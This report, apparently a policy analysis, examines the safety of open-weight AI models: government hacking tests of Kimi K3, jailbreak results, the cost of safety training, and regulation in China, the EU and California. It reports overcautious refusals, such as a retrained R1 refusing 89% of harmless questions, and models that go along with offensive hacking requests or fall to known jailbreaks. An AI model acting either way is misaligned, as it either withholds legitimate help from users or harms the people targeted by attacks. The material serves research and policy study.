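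The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the strongest American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gives it a way in and tells it to. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones, since nobody was defending it and setting off alarms had no consequences.

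The testers also found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from working on exploits and taking part in offensive operations when they asked it to. They published this on 23 July, before the weights were released, so they presumably tested a hosted version. The downloaded weights would have at most the same safeguards.

In this test, the testers switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models to measure the most those models could do. That is the right choice for a capability test, but it means nobody compared refusals, so the test doesn't show that the American models are better behaved than K3. The public versions of those models have their safeguards on.

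One reassuring result is that K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking, but there is little reason to credit Moonshot's safety work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests an explanation based on an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, that Moonshot trained K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced requests about hacking, so a model trained on its models' answers would see few good examples of it. If that is right, Anthropic's safeguards partly explain K3's weakness at hacking. But the accusation may be false, and Moonshot may simply have spent less effort on this kind of task.

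These results are also preliminary. The overall estimate of K3's hacking ability relies on ExploitBench alone, and the testers ran only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted.

### What have outsiders found in the other models?

UK AISI has also tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose model card contains no safety results. On 70 narrow hacking tasks, V4-Pro ranked between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two closed models from August and November 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). UK AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are now four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. DeepSeek estimated a gap of three to six months for reasoning in general, so V4's hacking skill seems to have roughly kept pace with its other abilities. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks.

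As for V4-Pro's refusals, the safety organisation FAR.AI found that a publicly known bypass for DeepSeek's previous model still worked on it.

For comparison, the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, which is not one of the five, tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve either medicine or weapons. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

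Qwen is the main evidence that a developer can report little about safety and still produce a model that refuses harmful requests fairly well. When Moonshot red-teamed four models in mid-2025, Alibaba had published about as little on the safety of Qwen3 as DeepSeek had on R1. Yet Qwen3 performed best of the four and R1 was near the bottom, so the length of their safety sections would not have predicted the difference.

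DeepSeek's own tests support the same conclusion. Qwen2.5, an older Alibaba model, scored slightly above OpenAI's closed o1 on public safety benchmarks, and DeepSeek had no obvious reason to favor Alibaba, one of its closest competitors. But under jailbreak attacks, Qwen2.5 gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as o1, so it was less robust than the best closed models.

Models from different firms are hard to compare because testers run some directly from their weights and reach others through a company's service, where a hidden filter may block some requests. Testers also choose their own questions, jailbreaks, reasoning settings and judges, and any of these can change a score by more than the difference between two models.

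*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a small independent audit, tested K3 in two setups. The first used Moonshot's own service, with reasoning on and the company's filter active. The second used the official weights hosted by another company, with reasoning off and no filter. Users will encounter both setups. But the host, the reasoning setting and the filter all change together, so even though the model is the same, we can't tell which of them caused any difference in the results.

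### Does length predict anything?

The answer depends on the test. For plain harmful requests, the section's length predicts very little. In Moonshot's tests, all four models handled plain requests about crime well, regardless of how much their developers had published. DeepSeek's plain questions were harder and showed larger differences between the models, but not in the order their developers' reporting would suggest, since GPT-4o gave more unsafe answers than Qwen2.5. Most large developers now seem to train their models to refuse obvious requests for help with a crime, whether or not they write about that training.

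Jailbreak results give slightly more support to the idea that a longer safety report means a safer model. gpt-oss has the longest safety documentation of the five developers' open models, and it resisted known jailbreaks well, although OpenAI chose those jailbreaks itself. The pattern does not hold outside that test. Qwen3 did well despite having no published safety results. R1 did very poorly in DeepSeek's tests, even though DeepSeek eventually wrote eleven pages about the model's safety.

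R1 also shows how the length of a safety section can mislead. DeepSeek published a number showing how badly R1 handles jailbreaks, while Microsoft summed up its own test of Phi-4-reasoning in one sentence without a figure. A reader who compares the two documents may worry more about R1, when the difference may be that DeepSeek was more candid. If readers punish developers for bad numbers but not for missing ones, the longer report will often make the model look worse.

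The length of a safety section doesn't indicate how dangerous a model's capabilities are. How well a model can hack or troubleshoot a virus experiment depends mainly on its size and training, and a safety section changes neither. The heavily documented gpt-oss was, if anything, slightly more capable in biology than its open rivals. A long report can show whether the developer measured the danger before releasing the weights. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss and published the results. For V4-Pro and K3, the public evidence on hacking comes from government testers.

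Developers who write long safety sections don't seem to train their models to refuse to hack, either. gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's hacking exercises, just as K3 went along with the government testers' requests and GLM-5.2 refused nothing in SaferAI's tests. Security professionals normally train on such exercises, so a model that refused them all would annoy the people who defend networks. Developers may have decided that the drawbacks of refusals outweigh the benefits here, especially when an attacker can remove them from an open-weight model.

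This evidence comes from a handful of developers and from tests designed for other purposes. A proper study would run a few dozen open-weight models without filters on the same jailbreaks and compare the results with the length and content of their safety reports. It would also have to control for size and release date, because newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training. Such a study might find a moderate relationship that these few cases are too noisy to reveal.

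A company that wants to know how an open-weight model handles jailbreaks would learn more from testing the model than from the length of its safety section. The developer's report matters most when no one else has published a test. Phi-4-reasoning appears in none of the outside tests described here, so the only public evidence on how it handles jailbreaks is Microsoft's one sentence.

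## What does safety work cost a developer that competes on benchmark scores?

Safety work takes computing power, staff and time, and it may lower the benchmark scores that a developer uses to promote its model. If it takes a lot of resources or lowers scores substantially, a company with close competitors has a good commercial reason to do little of it. The five developers disclose almost nothing about what they spend on safety, so most of the available figures come from academic researchers who added safety training to open reasoning models and measured the effects.

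### How much computing and data does safety training need?

Teaching a finished model to refuse harmful requests takes very little computing. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 safety examples took 10 to 15 minutes on eight Nvidia H200 chips. In *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes on eight much weaker chips.

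Safety training for a full-size model takes far more hardware. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 1,024 of Huawei's Ascend chips to give DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1 extra safety training. They used 15,000 examples and 500 training steps, but don't report how many hours the run took. A university would struggle to find that many chips, but a company that has just trained such a model already has them.

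The safety training examples are cheap to produce because other models write most of them. Wang and colleagues collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 existing sources and removed duplicates, which left 41,000. They had R1 answer each request with a written safety policy in its prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the answers. They kept only the examples with perfect scores, then selected 1,000 of those for variety.

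Even 1,000 examples may be more than a developer needs. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 examples were enough to make a small model start refusing harmful requests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) found that training on 30 prompts made another small model considerably safer, with little loss in its mathematics score. This is probably because these models can already recognise a harmful request, so the training only has to teach them to act on that recognition.

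Filtering the pretraining text is a bigger job. The filter that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1% as much computing as the training run, so it would add less than $500,000 to a $50 million run. A mistake may cost more. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may not discover a faulty filter until the end of a long training run, and might then have to retrain the model from scratch.

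### How many points does a model lose?

Huang and colleagues tested whether a developer can make a reasoning model safe without making it worse at reasoning. They fine-tuned copies of s1.1-32B, which other researchers had built from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, on two sets of 1,000 harmful requests. In DirectRefusal, which Huang's team assembled, every answer is a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, which another team made, the model reasons at length before it answers. Huang's team tested each copy on two sets of mathematics problems and the science questions of GPQA Diamond, then sent it 1,000 harmful requests.

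Before safety training, the model averaged 63.4% on the reasoning tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of the harmful requests. Safety training with DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but it also lowered the reasoning average to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the original Qwen model scored before any reasoning training. SafeChain reduced both figures less, to 56.3% on reasoning and 30.8% harmful answers.

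Huang and colleagues call this loss the safety tax, and they conclude that it seems unavoidable when a developer adds safety after reasoning training. Their results for two other models vary more. Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of a model distilled from R1 by only one point, but it lowered LIMO's by eight points and didn't make LIMO any safer.

In the same experiment, the original Qwen model gave harmful answers to only 16.7% of the requests, so training it to reason had undone much of its earlier safety training. A developer might therefore need to do more safety training after training a model to reason. Reasoning may weaken refusals even when the weights stay the same. Latif and colleagues switched Qwen3's reasoning mode on and off at four model sizes, and the share of unsafe answers was 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points higher with reasoning on.

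Wang and colleagues found a much smaller loss in reasoning. They fine-tuned five models distilled from R1 on their 1,000 examples and report that safety improved by 40% on average while reasoning fell by 1.1%. Of the three smallest models, the 7-billion-parameter one lost the most, at three points.

*RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports no overall loss after training on 15,000 examples that R1 had written. The average looks slightly better because it includes TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, on which all five models improved. Without that test, four of the five lost between 0.8 and 1.9 points, and the fifth gained about one. Coding scores fell at every model size.

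Later experiments with the same datasets gave puzzling results. Xie and colleagues trained a small model on STAR-1, and it lost 17 points. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on DirectRefusal, which had caused a 31-point loss in the original study, and none lost more than five. The scores below are averages over different benchmarks, so they are only comparable within a row.

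| Study | Model | Safety data | Reasoning before (%) | Reasoning after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | R1-distilled, 7B | STAR-1 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | R1-distilled, 32B | RealSafe-R1 | 71.0 (without TruthfulQA) | 69.9 (without TruthfulQA) |
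| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 |
| Lee and colleagues | R1-distilled, 8B | DirectRefusal | 67.7 | 62.9 |
| Lee and colleagues | R1-distilled, 8B | the model's own answers | 67.7 | 67.6 |

### Why do the results differ so much?

The loss in benchmark scores depends partly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. Training on a narrow set of refusals at a high learning rate can easily damage a model, whatever the refusals contain. Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues used a rate five times as high as Wang and colleagues and ten times as high as Zhang and colleagues. Lee and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, leaves the original ones unchanged, and tends to preserve what a model can already do.

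The source of the safety examples also matters. Xie and colleagues suspected that training on another model's safety answers pulls a model away from its own way of reasoning. To test this, they had the model rewrite the answers in its own words before training on them. With DirectRefusal, the reasoning average rose from 18.5% to 48.7%, and the model still gave safe answers 96% of the time, but its reasoning average remained nine points lower than before safety training.

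Lee and colleagues had each model write its own refusals from scratch. They told a frozen copy of the model that a request was harmful and that it should refuse, then trained the model on the answers that passed a filter. None of the seven models' reasoning scores fell by more than one point, and some rose. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 38% to 10%. When they instead trained a small Qwen3 model on refusals from an R1-distilled model of similar size, its reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. This fits the results for STAR-1, whose examples R1 wrote. Training on those examples did little damage to reasoning in models distilled from R1 and much more in s1.1-7B, although the learning rates also differed.

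Developers can also train for safety and reasoning together. At each training step, Sun and colleagues compute two updates to the model's weights, *s* to make it safer and *r* to make it reason better. If the dot product *s·r* is negative, the updates conflict, and the researchers replace *s* with *s* − (*s·r* / *r·r*) *r*. This removes the part of the safety update that works directly against reasoning and keeps the rest.

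Sun and colleagues say this effectively eliminates the safety tax, but the guarantee strictly holds only for very small steps. Their 7-billion-parameter model lost less than a point on average, but it lost six points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The full-size R1 lost 1.3 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and their main comparison doesn't include its mathematics or coding scores.

Safety training can also make a model less useful in ways that reasoning tests don't measure. After Zhang and colleagues' training, their 7-billion-parameter model refused 89% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 8%. The 32-billion-parameter model refused 19%.

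A careful developer should therefore expect to lose zero to three benchmark points, while a careless one could lose thirty. Most of the experiments use small models and add safety training at the end, so they are a rough guide to what DeepSeek or Moonshot would lose on a new flagship model.

### What happened when Microsoft retrained R1?

Microsoft's retrained version of R1 provides a test of safety training on a full-size model. Microsoft published it in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, and GitHub (2025) made it available to developers on 17 April. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* model page describes the additional data as 110,000 safety-related examples from Tulu 3, a public training set, and about 350,000 examples in many languages on subjects where people had reported bias in R1, including topics that are politically sensitive in China. R1 itself wrote the reasoning and answers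 for both sets.

Both models have the same 671-billion-parameter base, so the differences come from Microsoft's training. The safety test consists of 320 HarmBench requests.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 (%) | MAI-DS-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded, judged by the answer | 44.1 | 20.9 |
| Harmful requests that succeeded, judged by the chain of thought | 39.4 | 13.4 |
| Chemical and biological requests that succeeded (answer) | 35.7 | 14.3 |
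| Cybercrime requests that succeeded (answer) | 51.9 | 38.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 53.1 | 63.2 |

Microsoft halved R1's rate of harmful answers and lost almost nothing on the capability tests. Its figures imply that about half of the safety gain came from copyright requests, such as those for song lyrics. Without them, the rate still fell from about 34% to 19%. Microsoft didn't report results under jailbreaks, where R1 was weakest.

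Microsoft ran the 30 AIME problems only twice, too few runs to detect a small loss in capability. The jump on LiveCodeBench may be partly due to the test's limit on answer length, which would favour a model that reasons more briefly.

The effects of the two datasets are also hard to separate. Perplexity, a search company, had already retrained R1 to answer the politically sensitive questions. On Microsoft's test, Perplexity's version gave harmful answers 48.1% of the time, slightly more often than the original. This suggests that Microsoft's version became safer because of the safety examples, not the political ones.

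DeepSeek could probably have done the same. The safety examples were public and R1 generated the answers, so the main expense was the training run. In its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, the company rates the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### What do staff and outside testers cost?

This cost is the hardest to estimate because neither the developers nor their reviewers publish prices. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss gives some idea of the scale. It needed biologists to set the expert baselines, a research team to play the attacker, and time to act on the outside reviewers' recommendations. Such work costs about the same whether the developer is large or small.

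Safety work is a heavier burden for a start-up. Moonshot has about 300 people, so a safety team of ten would be about 3% of its workforce, but a negligible share of Microsoft's. This difference in size could explain why Moonshot has published nothing like OpenAI's worst-case study, but not why Microsoft's report on Phi-4-reasoning is so thin.

Content-safety tests need much less labour, because another model can label the answers. Most of the work goes into writing the questions, which a developer can reuse on its next model.

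### How long did safety delay gpt-oss?

OpenAI postponed its open model twice, only the second time for safety reasons. It had planned to release the model before the end of June 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then announced that the research team had made unexpected progress and needed more time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*.

OpenAI announced the second delay on Friday 11 July, a week before the planned launch. Altman wrote that the company needed time to "run additional safety tests" (BGR, *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*) and gave no new date. Aidan Clark, speaking for the research team, said the standard for an open model was high because "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). OpenAI released the weights on 5 August (Fortune,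 2025), so the safety delay lasted about three weeks.

OpenAI's stated reason for waiting is believable, since it published a worst-case study with the model and the 14 business days it allowed for reviewers' changes come to nearly three weeks. But Chinese developers were releasing strong open models that July, including Kimi K2, several versions of Qwen3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. The software developer Willison (2025) wondered whether OpenAI was also waiting until its model was clearly better than these. No public evidence settles this, and both reasons could have contributed.

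During the three weeks that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for testing, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 nearly caught up with it in OpenAI's biology comparison. OpenAI therefore lost some of its lead, though the model still attracted many users. Altman described gpt-oss as the result of "billions of dollars of research", and three weeks of testing is a small expense compared with that sum.

The delays may be growing. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The newest releases it lists aren't open-weight, so this is weak evidence of how long a second open model would take.

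### What do the headline tables measure?

Even a small drop in scores could matter if customers choose models by rank. None of the 110 rows in the main results tables for DeepSeek's R1 and V4-Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a safety test. The rows cover mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge, long documents and agent tasks. OpenAI and Microsoft report safety results in separate sections of their documents, so a reader who looks only at the capability scores can miss them.

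Similarly, the best-known public rankings don't rank models by how well they refuse harmful requests. LMArena asks people to choose between two anonymous answers, and Artificial Analysis combines tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding into an index. Microsoft retrained MAI-DS-R1 partly for safety, but its catalogue page for the model lists a "quality index" of 0.87 and no equivalent figure for safety.

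Some benchmarks penalise refusals. Refusals lowered R1's score on Chinese SimpleQA, and they could have lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Moonshot's own coding benchmark by as much as 12.5 points. A developer that cares only about its ranking on such benchmarks would benefit from training its model to refuse less.

This pressure is limited because most benchmarks contain nothing that a sensible model would refuse. Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent, for example, doesn't change a model's score on the AIME maths benchmark. Rankings mostly don't measure safety, and safer behaviour lowers a model's score only in a few areas, such as hacking and politics.

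A developer can take safety seriously in training and still advertise other strengths, as Microsoft did with its newer reasoning model. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* explains that the same reinforcement learning process trained the model for both safety and capability, with a reward that penalised unsafe answers and needless refusals. But the launch announcement, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), opens with software engineering, mathematics and a blind comparison in which people preferred the model to one from Anthropic.

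### Do refusals cost a model its users?

Refusals do not seem to have driven users away from gpt-oss, even though OpenAI documented more safety training for it than any of the other four developers did for their models. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, while R1 averaged about 1.4 million downloads a month over its first eight months, for a total of 10.9 million.

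The comparison is rough because automated systems download the same model repeatedly, gpt-oss-120b is much easier to run than R1, and OpenAI is well known. gpt-oss-120b might also have had even more downloads if it refused fewer requests. Still, these figures are no evidence that safety training drove away large numbers of users.

Usage figures for Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 don't suggest that safety attracts users. The model was free, scored nearly as well as R1 on capability tests, and gave harmful answers about half as often. In October 2025, its Hugging Face page, *MAI-DS-R1*, showed 284 downloads in the past month. According to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*, no company has offered the model through OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many models, since 12 December 2025.

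There were other reasons for the low number of downloads: DeepSeek had released a stronger version of R1 in May, few people can run a model that large, and Microsoft's cloud customers could use it without going through Hugging Face. But if many businesses had been looking for a safer R1, it would probably have had more than 284 downloads. In their study of model cards, Chae and colleagues found almost no link between a model's downloads and the governance information on its card, which also suggests that demand for safer models is weak.

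Adoption matters a great deal to these companies. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes an analyst who believes American labs risk losing ground if Chinese models are the easiest for developers to adopt. A company that wants to be the default choice has good reason to improve its models' speed, price and coding skill, but download counts give it little sign that it should spend on safety.

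### Is cost enough to explain light investment?

The best argument that safety work puts a developer at a disadvantage is that these companies compete over very small differences. If two flagship models are two points apart on GPQA, a two-point loss from safety training could decide which one leads the table. A developer might also not know in advance whether it will lose one point or ten, and finding a method that works takes additional experiments.

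The risk of lower benchmark scores could explain why a developer would hold back on safety training, but it can't explain missing safety tests, because testing a model doesn't change its weights and so can't lower its scores. Moonshot and DeepSeek could have reused their old content-safety tests on Kimi K3 and V4, so another table of results would have taken very little work.

The developers also make similar sacrifices when they expect something in return. Alibaba's researchers gave up a few points in mathematics and coding to make Qwen3 more versatile, and Microsoft's team put far more care into Phi-4-reasoning's mathematics scores than into reporting its jailbreak test. These companies can test carefully and accept the loss of a few points, but they seem less willing to do so for safety because they gain less from it.

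Cost is a better explanation for the lack of worst-case studies. Simulating an attacker, hiring biologists and waiting for outside reviewers takes weeks and a specialised team, which a company of 300 people may reasonably decide it can't spare. The lack of any reward for them probably still matters more, because DeepSeek and Alibaba have the money and haven't published such a study either. OpenAI paid for one although neither the leaderboards nor the download counts gave it an obvious reason to, so its motive was probably its own safety policy, the law or its reputation.

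## What do Chinese, European and American rules require of open-weight developers?

No Chinese, EU or California rule appears to have required any of the five developers to publish safety test results for the open models compared so far. China mainly regulates services that companies offer to the public, the European Union regulates models, and California regulates the few companies that train the very largest models. These rules give only limited support to the idea that OpenAI tested gpt-oss so thoroughly because the law required it, or that Chinese law explains why Alibaba and DeepSeek publish so little.

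### Whom do China's generative AI rules cover?

China's main rules are the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Companies and universities are exempt if they develop or use a model without offering the public a service.

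The Measures therefore cover the chatbots and APIs that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot run in China, but they don't mention weights. A developer who posts weights for download isn't obviously providing a service, and a business abroad that runs them on its own machines isn't serving the Chinese public. On the most natural reading, publishing weights creates no duty by itself, but a company that uses downloaded weights to build a public chatbot in China becomes a provider with its own duties.

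A provider is legally responsible for its service's output as a producer of online content. It must keep that output free of material that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism, violence or obscenity, or discriminates by race, faith, sex, age and several other traits. When it finds illegal content, it must stop the output, take steps such as retraining the model, and report the content to the authorities.

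If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the state. The wording is vague, but a popular chatbot almost certainly qualifies. In practice, a company tests its own model and submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials run their own tests before approving the service. The regulator publishes the names of approved services but not the test results. The registry listed 3,739 tools from about 2,353 firms in April 2025, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, which took the figures from a paper on these rules and describes the filings as largely opaque.

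Penalties come mostly from other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or set a deadline for corrections. In serious cases they can suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked, but none of these measures affects copies of R1 running on servers outside China.

### What the Chinese standard tests

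The detailed requirements are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard GB/T 45654. It was developed from a February 2024 technical document and took effect in November 2025. The standard is recommended, so companies aren't strictly bound by it. But one of its stated purposes is to support the filing procedure, so a company that ignored it would presumably find approval harder to get. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are among the organisations that drafted it, but Moonshot is not.

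The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and public order, from subversion to pornography, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's health, reputation or privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. To test for them, a provider should build:

- a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with 50 or more for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 or more for each of the others
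- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse
- at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, heroic martyrs, gender and health
- a library of at least 10,000 keywords

The provider should update the questions every month and the keywords every week. It should also check its training data, and it can't use any source in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each kind of data, and at least 96% of these have to be clean.

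At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard defines these answers as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a provider can't meet the requirement by filtering an unsafe model's output. If a developer trains a model to meet the 90% mark for its own service and then publishes the same model, the open weights include that safety training.

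DeepSeek's published tests give a rough idea of how demanding this is. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of plain risky questions without its filter and 8.5% with it. By that measure, R1 would pass the 90% test only with its filter. But DeepSeek wrote its own questions, half of them in English, and used different criteria. It also released R1 before the standard took effect, so these figures don't show that it broke a rule.

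The standard leaves out most of what OpenAI examined in its worst-case study. It does not test a model's knowledge of how to make pathogens or break into networks. The closest items on its list are the promotion of terrorism and a general entry for content that other laws prohibit. Providers must watch for malicious inputs, but the question bank has no quota for jailbreaks. The standard also does not test what happens after someone fine-tunes the weights.

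It does have a section on models that run on a user's own device, which requires the provider to include a safety module with a keyword library and update it regularly. That could work for a phone app, where the provider controls the software, but it can't work for a file that people copy and run with whatever software they choose.

### Safety work that only regulators see

These rules could produce a fair amount of safety work that the public never sees. A company preparing a chatbot for approval writes thousands of risky questions, finds the ones its model answers badly, and fine-tunes the model on better answers. The standard recommends this process and calls for new assessments after important updates. The company then shows the results to officials. Under the Interim Measures, officials can make the company explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms, but they must keep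 its commercial secrets confidential.

The provider has to tell users much less: who the service is for, its limits, the personal information it collects, and a summary of the models and algorithms it uses. DeepSeek has a public page on the basic principles and training methods of its models, which may exist partly to meet this duty. A company can publish such a page without reporting how often its model gives unsafe answers.

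This would explain why Qwen3 resisted Moonshot's attacks well although its developer, Alibaba, had published no safety results. Alibaba runs a public service in China, so it had a legal reason to train its models to refuse, but not to write about that training. The same rules probably explain some of R1's refusals on Chinese factual questions.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much safety work the rules produce. The American research centre CSET, in a note to its English translation of the standard, doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese developers compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. Some of the work is also irrelevant to the risks that worry biologists and security researchers. Training a model to avoid subversive content doesn't teach it to decline a question about growing a virus, though a company that has built the questions, judges and training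 examples for one subject can extend them to another with fairly little extra work.

Companies that file confidentially can still publish their own results, as Moonshot did with its tests of Kimi K2. Those that don't publish may have political reasons. DeepSeek completed an evaluation of severe risks but didn't publish it, according to unnamed sources in a South China Morning Post report relayed by Digitimes. Experts in the same account say Chinese firms are discreet because Beijing is vigilant about AI threats and the firms don't want to erode market confidence. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, says that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, publish risk reports partly to help them raise money.

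### How does Beijing treat the weights themselves?

Chinese officials have discussed the risks of open weights but have not placed binding safety duties on their release. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the internet regulator issued in September 2025 with contributions from Alibaba and others. The framework warns that a flaw in an open base model can spread to everything built on it, and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models.'" Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these risks.

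The framework's remedy for open models is much weaker than its warning about them. It only calls for stronger assessment of how their security flaws spread. Elsewhere, it recommends keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data, which would also help with open weights. The framework is guidance, so nobody can be fined for ignoring it. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would.

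In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. The government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3, so it evidently found the risk acceptable. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and foreign users. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because the state already monitors its internet closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger for a change.

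In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed a change that could give the government more control over the weights. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of banned and restricted exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026). Until the revised list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer or license any of these technologies abroad. The draft leaves out technology that is already open source or in published papers.

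China's Ministry of Commerce treats open-sourcing AI technology as a form of export, but would grant it an automatic licence almost immediately, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026). Under the ministry's draft revision of its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports, a developer would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers, but not to sell API access to it. In explaining the draft, the ministry didn't make the automatic licence depend on any safety test.

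The list could still cause trouble for open developers. The draft would ban exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. A strong coding model can do some of both, so the effect on open developers depends largely on how broadly officials interpret these categories. The draft would also ban exports of core technology for large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

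The draft hasn't stopped new releases. In late November, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), a celebratory article in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, reported that Moonshot had recently released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world.

### What does the EU require of an open model?

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and offering weights for download can count. Article 53 contains four duties. The provider must:

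- keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request
- give the businesses that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

The first two duties don't apply if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. European rules therefore don't require developers of ordinary open models to test them for safety or publish the results.

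The EU exemption depends on the licence. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict use once a company has a certain number of users, or that require a separate commercial licence for some uses. DeepSeek's MIT licence has no such conditions. Moonshot makes large commercial users of Kimi K3 buy a licence, so K3 probably doesn't qualify. If it doesn't, Moonshot has to keep the full documentation.

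A developer also loses the exemption if its model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, run evaluations that include adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. No other part of the Act requires anything like OpenAI's work on gpt-oss.

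### Which open models cross the threshold?

A common estimate of pretraining compute is *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of training tokens. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so *N* can be far below the total.

The largest Qwen3 model uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters per token. Training it on 36 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly half the 10²⁵ threshold. Phi-4-reasoning uses all 14 billion of its parameters for each token, so its base model would have needed about 119 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more than any of these companies reports. OpenAI says training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Even if every chip had run at its full 16-bit speed, the total would be about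 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro is much closer to the threshold. It uses 49 billion parameters per token, so training it on about 34 trillion tokens would take 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Alibaba had already trained Qwen3 on more text than that a year earlier, and reinforcement learning adds to the total compute. It is quite possible that V4-Pro counts as a systemic-risk model and that DeepSeek owes the AI Office a set of evaluations. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, is at least as likely to qualify.

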